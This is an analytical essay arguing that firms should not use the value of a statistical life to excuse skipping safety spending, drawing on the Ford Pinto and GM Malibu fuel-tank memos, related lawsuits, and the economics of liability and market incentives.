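# Why a firm should not use the value of a statistical life to justify skipping safety spending on its products

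## What the value of a statistical life is, and what it was made to decide

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that add up to one expected death avoided. Economists estimate it mostly from wages, and government agencies use it to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In the United States it is somewhat more than ten million dollars. No agency can pay for every possible reduction in risk, and the VSL lets an agency use the same rate to weigh money against risk for car roofs, drinking water and factory smoke.

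Manufacturers face a decision that looks much the same. A stronger fuel tank would add to the cost of each vehicle and prevent some deaths. A firm that leaves it out may cite the official figure to argue that the stronger tank was not worth the money. Whether that argument is ethically acceptable depends on what the figure measures, and on who pays and who gains when a government uses it.

### From a wage to a figure

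Most American estimates start from the labour market. Some jobs are more dangerous than others, and employers generally have to pay more to fill them. Researchers compare wages across jobs, adjust for other differences between the workers and between the jobs, and treat what remains as pay for the risk. The economist Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives a worked case. Suppose a worker receives $910 a year for a job with an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Then 10,000 such workers together receive $9.1 million, and on average one of them will die of the job that year. The VSL is the payment divided by the risk:

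$910 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9.1 million

The same calculation works with what people would pay to reduce a risk. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public explainer from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of asking 100,000 people how much they would pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would die. The wage example measures willingness to accept, the least a person would take to bear an added risk, while the survey measures willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to reduce a risk. Economic theory predicts that the two are about equal when the risk is very small, and agencies use one figure for both. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options also provide evidence, but most of it comes from wages, and critics dispute how much a wage can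 reveal about what a worker knew and accepted.

The multiplication holds only for small risks. None of the 10,000 workers has agreed to die for $9.1 million, and hardly any of them could raise that sum to save their own life. EPA says the figure is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency once proposed dropping the name "value of a statistical life" because it brings to mind a mugger who demands your money or your life. It suggested instead a value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, a VSL of $10 million becomes $10 per person per micro-risk, which is arithmetically the same but sounds much less like the price of a human being.

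### Before the harm and after it

A VSL applies before anyone is hurt, when nobody can tell which of the 10,000 will die. A court awards compensatory damages afterwards, to make good the losses of a known victim or of a family now without that person's income. Viscusi describes the VSL as a price for deterrence and the award as a kind of insurance. The VSL is much larger. Across a large set of US studies that Viscusi reviewed, it averaged $14 million, for workers who earned an average of $43,767 a year. That is 320 years of pay, so someone who works for 40 years earns about an eighth of the VSL.

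The common statement that awards are about a tenth of the VSL comes from comparing the VSL with lost earnings, a principal part of compensatory damages. The figure is rough because it isn't based on a sample of actual awards and leaves out punitive damages, which courts add to punish and deter. But even a rough factor of ten matters a great deal to a designer. A machine guard that costs $3 million for each expected death it prevents looks wasteful if a death is valued at $1 million, and worthwhile if it is valued at $10 million. American carmakers of the 1970s and 1980s, including Ford in its Pinto memo, valued deaths at the lower level.

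### A rule that fails

Governments use the VSL in cost-benefit analysis, which values all the gains and losses of each option in money and chooses the option with the largest net gain. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to do this for major regulations, and later presidents kept some form of the requirement. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2025), a law review article critical of the practice, gives the example of a rule that would cost $12 million and remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of 100,000 people, preventing one expected death. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $2 million less than the cost, so the rule fails.

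The case for dropping the rule is clearer per person, though to many people it looks like letting someone die to save two million dollars. Each of the 100,000 people values the protection at $100. If they also have to pay for the rule, it costs each of them $120. An agency that drops the rule spares them a purchase they would have turned down and leaves them the money for something they want more, which may well be some other kind of safety.

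So the argument depends on the people who pay for a rule being the people it protects. Viscusi says this is mostly true of transport rules, because in a competitive market the cost of a safer car or aircraft goes into the price of the car or the ticket. EPA makes a similar point about pollution rules, whose costs reach the public as taxes or, more often, as higher prices. The two groups overlap less for pollution rules, since a person can breathe a factory's smoke without buying its products.

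When the people who pay for a rule are not the people it protects, an agency does the same cost-benefit arithmetic but justifies it by the compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if those who gain from it could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. If a rule costs one group $8 million and protects another group that values the protection at $10 million, the protected group could repay the $8 million and still be $2 million ahead, so the rule passes. The test also supports dropping the earlier $12 million rule if outsiders would have paid for it. Dropping the rule saves the outsiders $12 million, so they could give the exposed people $10 million, or $100 each, and keep the rest.

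The words "in principle" matter because the test does not require anyone to pay. In that last case, the exposed people still bear the risk, receive nothing, and had no share in the saving. EPA concedes that the test ignores how costs and benefits are distributed, and says that analysts will typically need to supplement it with other information. Waisman goes further, arguing that imposing a cost on a group for its own benefit differs morally from imposing it for someone else's benefit, and that this difference is lost when costs and benefits are added up. Waisman finds the VSL more defensible for the risks of using a product, where consumers benefit from the activity and tend to bear the cost of making it safer, than for pollution that falls on outsiders.

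Even for a government, finding that a rule's costs exceed its benefits does not settle whether to adopt it. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, and some statutes forbid one, as the Clean Air Act does for air quality standards. Elsewhere, presidential orders require the analysis, and EPA lists the result as one input among several, alongside ethical concerns and whether the rule could be enforced. A firm that defends skipping safety spending by saying it applied the government's test therefore gives the test more weight than the government does.

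### The official figures in 2026

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, in the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect on 20 March 2026. The department settled its method in 2013 and has since adjusted the figure for prices and real incomes, raising it from $9.1 million for 2012. The $10 million in the textbook examples is therefore on the low side, and the difference can change a decision, since the $12 million rule passes at $14.2 million but not at $10 million.

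In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, issued guidance under which its analysts would test their results with a VSL for children of about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and went back to one figure for all ages. The commission objected that the doubling rested on four studies of what people said they would pay, none of which dealt with product injuries, and that it implied the value of protecting a person halves on their eighteenth birthday. The commission also worried about appearing to inflate benefits to get the rules it wanted. For comparison, the notice gives the top of the range in the White House budget office's guidance, roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars.

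Whether the EPA still puts a money value on deaths avoided depends on the pollutant. It still generally advises analysts who value such deaths to start from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and update that figure to the year of the analysis. But in January 2026, in the economic analysis for a rule on combustion turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which lodge in the lungs. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, and said it would keep counting emissions of these pollutants until it trusted its models enough to resume putting a dollar value on the benefits. The halt as stated covers only those two pollutants, but by the agency's own account they had supplied most, if not all, of the monetized benefits of many air rules.

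The turbine analysis puts the rule's net cost savings at between $33.8 million and $87 million over eight years, but it reports the change in nitrogen oxides, which form both ozone and fine particles, in tons rather than dollars. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), an agency spokesperson said that declining to monetize a health effect is not the same as ignoring it. Economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, responded to the agency in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. One of their objections seems hard to answer: the agency gives no dollar figure for benefits because they are uncertain, yet it still gives dollar figures for costs, which are also uncertain.

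### The claim about firms

The claim here is that a firm should not use the value of a statistical life to excuse leaving a safety measure out of its own product, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear the risk. People who hold this view often have different objections in mind, and these should be considered separately because answering one may not answer the others.

Viscusi criticizes American carmakers for valuing lives in their analyses at the level of court awards, which was far too low. This is a serious charge about what the carmakers did, but it is weak support for the claim that firms should not use the VSL to justify skipping safety spending. It may even count against that claim, because the obvious remedy is for firms to adopt the VSL. Viscusi recommends that companies and agencies approach product safety in much the same way, with the same price on risk.

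Another complaint is that firms make the wrong comparison. A public comparison sets the full cost of a safety measure to everyone against the full value of the harm it prevents. A private comparison sets what the measure costs the firm against what the harm would cost the firm in payouts and lost sales. A firm that uses the right VSL does not necessarily make the public comparison. For example, a maker of space heaters might be able to add a cut-off switch to a whole production run for $12 million and prevent one expected death. With a VSL of $10 million, the switch fails the public comparison, so the firm leaves it out. If the price of the heaters falls to match, the buyers keep the $12 million and bear the risk, a trade they might have chosen for themselves. If the price stays the same, the firm keeps the money while the buyers still bear the risk. The VSL arithmetic is identical in both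 cases, but it was acceptable for a government because the people who go without the protection also keep the money, which is true here only if the price falls.

A last objection is that firms should not be the ones to decide, whatever number and comparison they use. An agency publishes its analysis, and its officials do not keep the money saved by rejecting a rule. When the product safety commission doubled its figure for children, outside economists objected in public comments, and the commission later cited those comments in explaining why it reversed itself. A firm can choose its figure in private, when its own profit depends on the choice and the people affected do not know it is being made. If this objection is sound, a better calculation will not fix the problem, though openness or outside review might.

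Cost still matters. Viscusi points out that cars built like tanks would kill fewer people but would also cost more, burn more fuel and pollute more. He also cites an example from the Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, who asked whether a regulation that saves ten lives a year for forty years is worth $100 billion. That is $250 million a life, more than seventeen times the Department of Transportation's figure. Breyer calculated that in a country willing to spend at that rate, each citizen would pay an extra $48,077 for a slightly safer car. A firm can accept this report's claim in full and still turn down safety measures that cost this much per life saved. It would need a reason it could give to the people who bear the risk, and the claim is that the VSL is not such a reason when the firm keeps the money it saves.

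The claim also leaves governments free to keep using the VSL. Some critics would stop them from using it for certain risks, as Waisman would for pollution, but that is a separate argument, and the EPA's recent change suggests some caution about it. Removing the dollar value of avoided deaths does not give those deaths more weight when costs are still counted in dollars. Resources for the Future expects the omission to make weaker rules more likely.

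## What Ford and General Motors counted when they priced deaths

The best-known case of a manufacturer putting a price on deaths is the Ford Motor Company's Pinto memo. The Pinto was a small, cheap car that went into production in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where it could rupture and catch fire if another car hit the Pinto from behind. Ford wrote the memo in 1973 for a different purpose from the one in the popular account, which says Ford left out an $11 part because paying off the victims would cost less. The $11 figure does appear in the memo. The papers that do bear on the car's design, as the courts describe them, deal with Ford's savings and put no price on a death.

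### Ford's table

Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the table from Ford's memo. The table's heading refers to a static rollover test, which checks whether a vehicle leaks fuel when turned over. Ford's analysts compared the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles that a change to the fuel system would prevent with the cost of making the change to every vehicle sold.

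| Item | Number | Value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

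The cost is almost three times the benefit, so on these numbers the change was not worth making. To find the value per death at which it would have paid for itself, subtract the injuries and the vehicles from the cost and divide the rest by the 180 deaths:

($137.5 million − $12.06 million − $1.47 million) ÷ 180 ≈ $690,000

That is about three and a half times the value Ford used. Ford probably valued the injuries too low as well, since serious burns cause severe pain and sometimes permanent disfigurement. If the values for deaths and injuries rise in the same proportion, the change breaks even at about $566,000 per death and $190,000 per burn.

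*Pinto Madness*, the 1977 Mother Jones article by Mark Dowie that made the memo famous, disputed other lines of the table. Dowie quoted a burn specialist's estimate that ten people survive a vehicle fire with burns for each one who dies, where Ford had assumed one. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefits rise to $158 million and exceed the cost of the change, even with a death valued at $200,000. The specialist may have been counting milder burns than Ford was, but the result depended on the injury count as much as on the price of a death. Dowie also reported that a rubber bladder inside the tank would have cost $5.08, less than half the $11 in Ford's table. At that price the total cost would be $63.5 million, still more than the benefits Ford calculated. However, Ford had tested the bladder in rear-end crashes, so it may not be the right part to price for a rollover test.

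### What the memo was for

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, rebutted the popular account in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, summarizes the main corrections. The memo covered American cars in general and dealt with rollovers, not rear impacts. It did not consider what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. Ford wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency then considering rules on fuel leaks.

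The table supports Schwartz. It multiplies the $11 by 12.5 million vehicles, at a time when Ford was building about half a million Pintos a year. The dates also support him, because the Pinto in the most famous lawsuit left the factory in October 1971, and a memo from 1973 cannot explain how Ford designed it. Even Mother Jones reported that Ford had attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation, which suggests that it was not a secret plan to let customers burn. Dowie nevertheless wrote that the $11 change would also have protected fuel tanks in rear-end collisions, but nothing in the table supports that.

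Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually deadly. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article that relies on Schwartz for much of its history, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire each year for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto did worse in the kind of crash that made it notorious, with a rate of 2.74 for fatal rear-end accidents with fire from 1975 to 1980, compared with 2.24 for other small cars. That comparison is rough, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no tank at the back, and the Pintos included later ones that Ford had improved. Most likely, the Pinto was about as dangerous as other small cars overall and had a real weakness at the rear.

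### Where the $200,000 came from

Viscusi writes that Ford based the $200,000 figure on what courts typically award to the estate of someone killed. If that were right, the memo would be close to a comparison of Ford's own costs, with each death counted at roughly what Ford would pay out. But Viscusi's footnote cites a general paper on wrongful-death compensation, published thirty years after the memo, and no document from Ford.

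Better evidence indicates that the figure came from NHTSA. Mother Jones, though critical of Ford, traced it to a 1972 NHTSA report that put the loss from a death at $200,725, which Ford rounded down. A teaching case from AGSM, an Australian business school, also attributes the figure to NHTSA and gives part of the agency's breakdown. Lost productivity accounts for $173,000, or 86 percent of the total, and the other items include $1,125 for medical care and $1,500 for property damage. Schwartz also concluded that the value was NHTSA's.

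So Ford was using the government's estimate of what a death cost society. The rest of the table fits that reading. It counts burned vehicles, a loss that would normally have fallen on their owners, and it has no line for settlements, legal fees or lost sales. The memo compared costs and benefits to society, using a very low value for a death.

Viscusi's complaint about the size of the number still holds after this correction. Court awards and NHTSA's estimate are similar in size because both consist mainly of lost earnings or output, and neither is a VSL. Under NHTSA's method, a retired person's death would count for very little.

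The correction makes the memo more awkward for anyone who thinks the official figure is a safe guide for firms, because Ford used that figure. Mother Jones also alleges that the car industry had pressed NHTSA to produce one so that companies would not have to name a price themselves. Dowie offers little support for the allegation, but the risk is real, because a firm that adopts an agency's number also takes on any mistakes in it, including some the firm may have lobbied for.

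### Papers that spoke of profit

Elsewhere, Ford did consider how safer fuel tanks would affect its profits. Terri Stubblefield, a passenger in a Ford Mustang II, died after a car travelling at about sixty miles an hour struck it from behind. The jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages, and the Georgia Court of Appeals considered the case in 1984 in *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield*. The court's opinion, as Viscusi quotes it, cites an internal memo estimating that a program to make fuel systems safer would reduce company profits by $109 million from 1973 to 1976. The memo recommended delaying the safety measures until 1976, to save $20.9 million compared with adopting them in 1974. The court found enough evidence for the jury to conclude that Ford had chosen to delay safety devices "in order to protect its profits".

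The quoted passages give only one side of a private comparison, what the measures would cost Ford. They do not weigh the $20.9 million against deaths, at $200,000 each or any other value, or even against the payouts that might follow from leaving the measures out. A better VSL would not have improved this calculation, because it did not put a value on deaths. Viscusi defends Ford on a smaller point. Another Ford document called a $2 million cost difference "marginal", which to an economist means additional, not trivial. Its writer may well have meant that, but this does not explain the $20.9 million.

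Similar evidence decided the Pinto case. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger, survived with burns over his whole body. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded compensatory damages of $559,680 to Gray's heirs and $2,516,000 to Grimshaw. It also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages.

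On Ford's appeal, Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, set out the evidence in the light most favorable to the winning side. Appeal courts do this routinely, so the opinion describes what the jury was entitled to believe and is not a neutral history. In Ford's tests the fuel tank had failed at 21 miles an hour, when a proposed federal rule would have required cars to withstand 20. The opinion prices a long list of remedies:

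- side members and cross members to stiffen the rear, $2.40 and $1.80
- a rear axle housing without protruding bolts, $2.10
- a stronger bumper, $2.60
- eight more inches of crush space, $6.40
- a shield between the axle housing and the tank, $2.35
- a nylon bladder inside the tank, $5.25 to $8
- a tank above the axle with a protective barrier around it, $9.95

The first four items together cost $15.30. According to the opinion, they would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit it at 34 to 38 miles an hour, which covers most of the speeds estimated for the crash that killed Gray.

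Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, was the main witness on Ford's motives. He testified that top management knew the tank was vulnerable and that remedies were cheap, but went ahead to save money by omitting or delaying them. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Tamura also relied on a report that managers had discussed at a product review meeting in April 1971. The report covered the cost of meeting the proposed federal standard and the savings from deferring even minimal changes. It is probably the memo quoted in *Stubblefield*, since the descriptions match closely.

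Viscusi says that lawyers used the rollover analysis in court to portray Ford as callous. But Tamura's account of how management decided rests on Copp and on earlier reports, so the case against Ford survives the debunking of the popular story about the memo. That case still depends heavily on Copp. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that Copp later told Schwartz he had also been a major source for the *Mother Jones* article, so the magazine and the trial are not fully independent evidence.

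The appeal court upheld the finding against Ford and described the company's conduct as balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits. The trial judge had told Grimshaw to give up all but $3.5 million of the $125 million punitive award or face a new trial, and the appeal court let the lower sum stand.

"Balancing lives against profits" fits what Copp described but not the rollover table, which compares the cost of the change with a public benefit and leaves out profit. A similar public comparison would have been easy to make for the Pinto. Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road at over two million. At $15.30 a car, the four changes would have cost $30.6 million for two million cars. Counting deaths alone, at Ford's low value of $200,000 each, the changes would have had to prevent 153 deaths to justify that cost. At $690,000 a death, 45 would have been enough. Dowie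 claimed at least 500 burn deaths, which would have justified the spending three times over even at the low value, but Ford disputed such numbers. Disagreement over the number of deaths can therefore matter more than the dollar value assigned to each.

The compensatory damages are another reason to doubt that Ford based its table on court awards. Gray's heirs received almost three times the memo's value for a death, and Grimshaw received more than 37 times its value for a burn. One terrible crash is weak evidence of the average payout, but if every death and injury in the table had cost that much, the benefits would have come to about $555 million, four times the cost of the change.

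The closest match to the popular story is testimony from another case, *Miles v. Ford Motor Co.*, which concerned a seat belt part. An expert for the injured passenger said that Ford would put arbitrary values on deaths and injuries, add the cost of litigating them, and leave a defect alone if repairing it cost more than the total. Viscusi reports that a court later overturned the punitive award because NHTSA had found similar parts acceptable. The expert was describing a private comparison, but testimony from one side's witness about a company's habits is weaker evidence than a document in which Ford made such a comparison.

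### General Motors' $2.20

In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey wrote a short analysis for General Motors (GM) of deaths in fires fed by leaking fuel. Ivey put the number at no more than 650 to 1,000 a year and valued each death at $200,000. By his estimate the deaths cost $2.40 for each car then on the road and $2.20 for each new one. Viscusi's later reworking uses 55 deaths and five million new cars a year, and the same numbers reproduce Ivey's result:

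55 × $200,000 ÷ 5 million = $2.20

Ivey was uneasy about the exercise. He wrote that a human life was really beyond value and that no design could prevent every fuel fire unless the fuel itself would not burn. It is less clear than with Ford's table whether he was counting costs to the company or to society. He concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car "for G.M.", which suggests costs to the company. But his figure of $200,000 per death also matches NHTSA's rounded estimate. Viscusi likens the figure to average court awards but does not show where Ivey got it.

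The memo resurfaced in a lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, a GM car. The injured family's lawyers said that moving the fuel tank nine inches further from the bumper would have removed the danger for $8.59 a car. That is about four times Ivey's $2.20, so the move was not worth making by his numbers. It would have broken even if a death were valued at about $781,000, which is close to the break-even value for Ford's rollover change.

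Viscusi replaces $200,000 with $7 million, a typical VSL in the research available around the time of the trial. The 55 deaths are then worth $385 million, or $77 for each new car, far more than the $8.59. The correction is in the right direction but too large, because the $7 million is in 2000 dollars and US consumer prices rose almost fourfold between 1973 and 2000. In 1973 dollars the same VSL is about $1.8 million, or roughly $20 a car. People were also poorer in 1973 and would have paid somewhat less for safety, but the $1.8 million would have to fall by more than half before the $8.59 stopped being worthwhile.

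Both results also assume that moving the tank would have prevented all 55 deaths, which Ivey thought no design could do. If preventing them all is worth $77 a car, the move is worth its $8.59 cost if it prevents 11 percent of them. If it is worth $20 a car, the move has to prevent about 43 percent. However, Ivey counted only deaths and left out people who survived with burns. Viscusi also does not say what period the 55 deaths cover. If they are the deaths of a single year, the benefit per car is several times too low, because moving the tank would protect people for as long as the car was driven. On balance, the $8.59 still looks well spent, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much the benefit exceeds it.

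### The Malibu verdict

Patricia Anderson was approaching a red light in the Malibu with her four children and a family friend when a speeding drunk driver hit the car from behind. All six suffered severe burns. In July 1999 a jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensatory damages and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which Viscusi lists as the largest punitive award in any motor vehicle case. The punitive damages were later reduced to around $1 billion, according to *Polishing up the Pinto*.

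Viscusi reports that jurors used GM's advertising spending and its 1998 profit as benchmarks for the $4.8 billion. They did not derive it from any value for lives or injuries. One of the family's lawyers said afterwards that the jurors wanted to tell GM that "human life is more important than profits". The jurors themselves spoke less about profit. Juror Carl Vangelisti told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," and said that treating people as statistics was wrong. Another juror objected that there was no evidence the car was as safe as GM could have made it.

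These are three different complaints. Vangelisti's applies to NHTSA as much as to GM, because no agency can set a safety standard without treating people as numbers. No car could satisfy the other juror, because a maker can always add something. Only the lawyer's complaint concerns the difference between a firm and a government. A better number would not have answered any of these complaints, and Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors suggest that it might not have helped GM in court either.

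### With a better number

The two memos do support the charge that carmakers priced deaths too low. At a proper VSL of $1.8 million, preventing the 180 deaths in Ford's table is worth $324 million, and the rollover change easily passes a cost-benefit test. Moving GM's tank also passes if it would have prevented about half the deaths.

But a higher value for a death only raises the cost at which a safety measure stops being worthwhile. At $40 a vehicle, the rollover change would have cost $500 million and failed the cost-benefit test even with each death valued at $1.8 million. As with the space heaters, it would then have mattered whether buyers kept the $40 through a lower price, and Ford's table doesn't show whether they would have. The memo in *Stubblefield* is more revealing, because it discusses the cost of safer fuel systems as a reduction in Ford's profits.

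## How a firm's sum differs from the public's sum

The cost of a safer fuel system to the public differs from its cost to the firm's profits, and the benefits differ even more. Two formulas show why.

### The two formulas

In the public comparison, a fix is worth making when

number of cars × cost per car < deaths prevented × VSL

The full cost counts, whether the firm's owners or its customers pay it. Injuries and burned vehicles would add to the right side, as they did in Ford's table, but deaths alone are enough to show how the comparison works.

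In the private comparison, the same fix is worth making for the firm when

number of cars × cost per car × (1 − pass-through) < deaths prevented × chance of paying × average payout + profit on lost sales

Pass-through is the share of a change in the firm's costs that reaches buyers as a change in price. If the firm can add 60 percent of the cost to the price, only the other 40 percent comes out of its profits. On the right side, a death costs the firm money only if someone connects it to the product and makes the firm pay, and the firm then pays the payout, not the VSL. The lost sales are those the firm would lose if it left the fix out, because buyers would hear of the danger and go elsewhere.

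Suppose a firm makes a million cars, and a design change would prevent four deaths over the cars' lifetimes. The VSL is $10 million. The firm has a 30 percent chance of having to pay for each death, and when it does pay, it pays $2 million on average. The fix is worth 4 × $10 million = $40 million to the public, or $40 a car. It is worth 4 × 0.3 × $2 million = $2.4 million to the firm, or $2.40 a car, leaving out pass-through and lost sales for now. Because the average payout is below the VSL, the $40 falls to $8, and the 70 percent chance of paying nothing reduces the $8 to $2.40.

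| Cost of the fix per car | Public's net gain if the firm fits it | Firm's net gain if it skips it |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $38 million | −$0.4 million |
| $20 | $20 million | $17.6 million |
| $50 | −$10 million | $47.6 million |

Both comparisons favour a $2 fix and reject a $50 one. They conflict at every cost between $2.40 and $40.

At $20 a car, the firm gains $17.6 million by leaving out a part that would have made the public $20 million better off. Most people would call that wrong. A firm that applied the VSL would have to fit the part, so this is not an example of a firm using the VSL as an excuse, and a critic can make the case against the firm with the official figure alone.

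At $50 a car, the fix costs $10 million more than its benefits are worth even in the public comparison, so this case is the real test of the ethical claim. The firm can use an agency's method, with the right VSL and an honest count of deaths, and reach the same answer as the agency. If it is still wrong for the firm to rely on that answer, the reason cannot be an error in the sum.

### When profit and public benefit agree

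Economists point out that a firm can do what is best for the public without trying to. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves the user $100 in accident losses. If buyers understand this, they will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so manufacturers will fit it even if nobody can sue them. In principle, perfectly informed buyers would get every precaution that is worth more than it costs.

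In the private formula, this effect appears as lost sales. Buyers who understood the $20 fix would pay up to $40 for it, so a rival could fit it, charge $30 more and take the first firm's customers. If the firm earns $2,000 on each car, losing 8,800 sales out of a million, less than one percent, would wipe out its $17.6 million gain.

Sales can fall much further than that. Polinsky and Shavell report that the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla lost 90 percent of its juice sales in 1996, when bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Safety can also attract buyers. Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly because its planes carried a parachute for the whole aircraft. Carmakers began fitting electronic stability control,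 which reduces skids and rollovers, before the government required it, apparently because customers wanted it.

If a firm always had to pay the VSL of $10 million for each death its product caused, the fix would be worth $40 a car to the firm as well as to the public, even if buyers knew nothing about the risk. When some deaths escape notice, Viscusi would divide the VSL by the chance of detection. With a 30 percent chance, the firm would owe $33.3 million for each death traced to it, and its expected payout would be 4 × 0.3 × $33.3 million, which is again $40 million. Viscusi recognizes that this chance is hard to determine at trial, because the firm's conduct has already come to light and a jury would have to estimate how likely that had seemed when the firm made its choice. Courts have not adopted the method.

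Informed buyers would refuse to pay $50 for a fix whose protection they value at $40, and a fully liable firm would rather pay $40 million in damages than $50 million for parts. This is a good argument for skipping the fix, provided those conditions hold.

### How the conditions fail

Four deaths in a million cars is one for every 250,000 cars, a risk too small for any owner to discover by driving. Polinsky and Shavell accept that buyers react weakly to harms that are rare, hard to trace, slow to appear or concealed. They expect buyers to have better information about widely sold products, because journalists and regulators look for problems that affect many people. That seems right once a danger has begun to show a pattern, but the information can take years to reach buyers. The television program *60 Minutes* covered the Pinto's fuel tank in June 1978, about eight years after Ford began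 making the car.

Even when buyers react to a danger, they react to what they believe about it. Perrier's share of the British market fell from 32 to 17 percent in the month after the company announced that its water contained benzene, but until then nobody had a reason to stop drinking it. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, a problem that a government study later blamed on drivers. In an article on whether product liability makes products safer, Viscusi adds that people tend to overestimate small risks of death, so buyers who have heard of a danger may demand more protection than the danger justifies. In the case of the million cars, the bigger problem is that buyers have not heard of the danger.

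The prospect of lost sales can even discourage a firm from fixing a defect, because recalling cars already on the road reveals the problem to the public. In a lawsuit over a minivan door latch, the family's lawyers alleged that Chrysler officials had concluded that hiding the defect and fighting the death claims would cost less than the bad publicity and lost sales from admitting it. Viscusi reports that a better latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. The allegation comes from the lawyers, not from a Chrysler document, but the comparison it describes counts only the firm's own costs.

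Harm to bystanders is a problem even when buyers know all the risks. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can't punish the manufacturer by refusing to buy the car. If three of the four deaths in the example were pedestrians, well-informed and self-interested buyers would pay only $10 a car to prevent the fourth, so the $20 fix would not sell. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for product liability is weak for many products but stronger when firms injure strangers, because the market does not penalize such harm.

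So bystanders, and buyers who don't know the risk, depend on the courts. But the firm partly controls the 30 percent chance that it will have to pay. Viscusi cites breast implant makers that settled claims over leaking implants confidentially and did not notify the Food and Drug Administration. Each secret settlement made it harder for the next patient to learn that others had the same problem. Even if every victim's family won, ordinary awards of $2 million would make the fix worth only $8 a car to the firm. Bankruptcy limits the payout further, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. Viscusi lists it among the cases that neither markets nor courts handle well.

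The safeguards can also fail together. Polinsky and Shavell describe a shield that would stop a lawnmower from throwing stones. Buyers may not ask for it, and regulators may not require it, because they don't understand what it does. A lawsuit might then give the manufacturer a reason to add the shield, but Polinsky and Shavell concede that a court could lack the same information and overlook the shield's value too.

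The law professor George Priest found that the growth in product lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s had no visible effect on accident rates. Studies of particular industries, including one of private aircraft, also found no effect. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that markets and regulators had already led firms to take most of the worthwhile precautions. But expected payouts too small to change a design, like the $2.40 in the example, would explain the results just as well.

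Payouts can also be too large. A 30 percent chance of one $100 million punitive award would add $30 a car to the firm's expected payouts, enough to make the $20 fix pay. Several such awards could push a firm into fitting the $50 one or dropping the product. Viscusi, who counted 100 awards of at least that size by 2008, objects that they are too unpredictable to guide designers. He and Michael Moore found that modest liability costs were associated with more research on new products, and very high costs with less. He also cites a study linking limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades, but it covered all accidents not involving motor vehicles, many of which have nothing to do with product design. A firm's expected payouts can therefore be higher or lower than a fix's value to the public, though for a hidden defect that causes a few scattered deaths, they are much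 more likely to be lower.

### A firm with market power

Competition can fail even if every buyer is well informed. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist may choose the wrong quality because it cannot tell from prices how much its more committed customers value quality. When the firm considers an improvement, it looks at the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy, because that buyer's valuation limits how much the firm can raise the price without losing sales. The public's sum depends on how much the average buyer values the improvement.

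Suppose the fix costs $20 a car. The average buyer would pay $40 for it, but the marginal buyer, who perhaps has less money, would pay only $15. If the firm wants to keep selling a million cars, it can raise the price by only $15, so it would lose $5 a car by including the fix. It therefore leaves the fix out, even though its customers together value it at $40 million and it would cost $20 million. If the marginal buyer instead cares more about safety than the average buyer, the firm provides too much of it.

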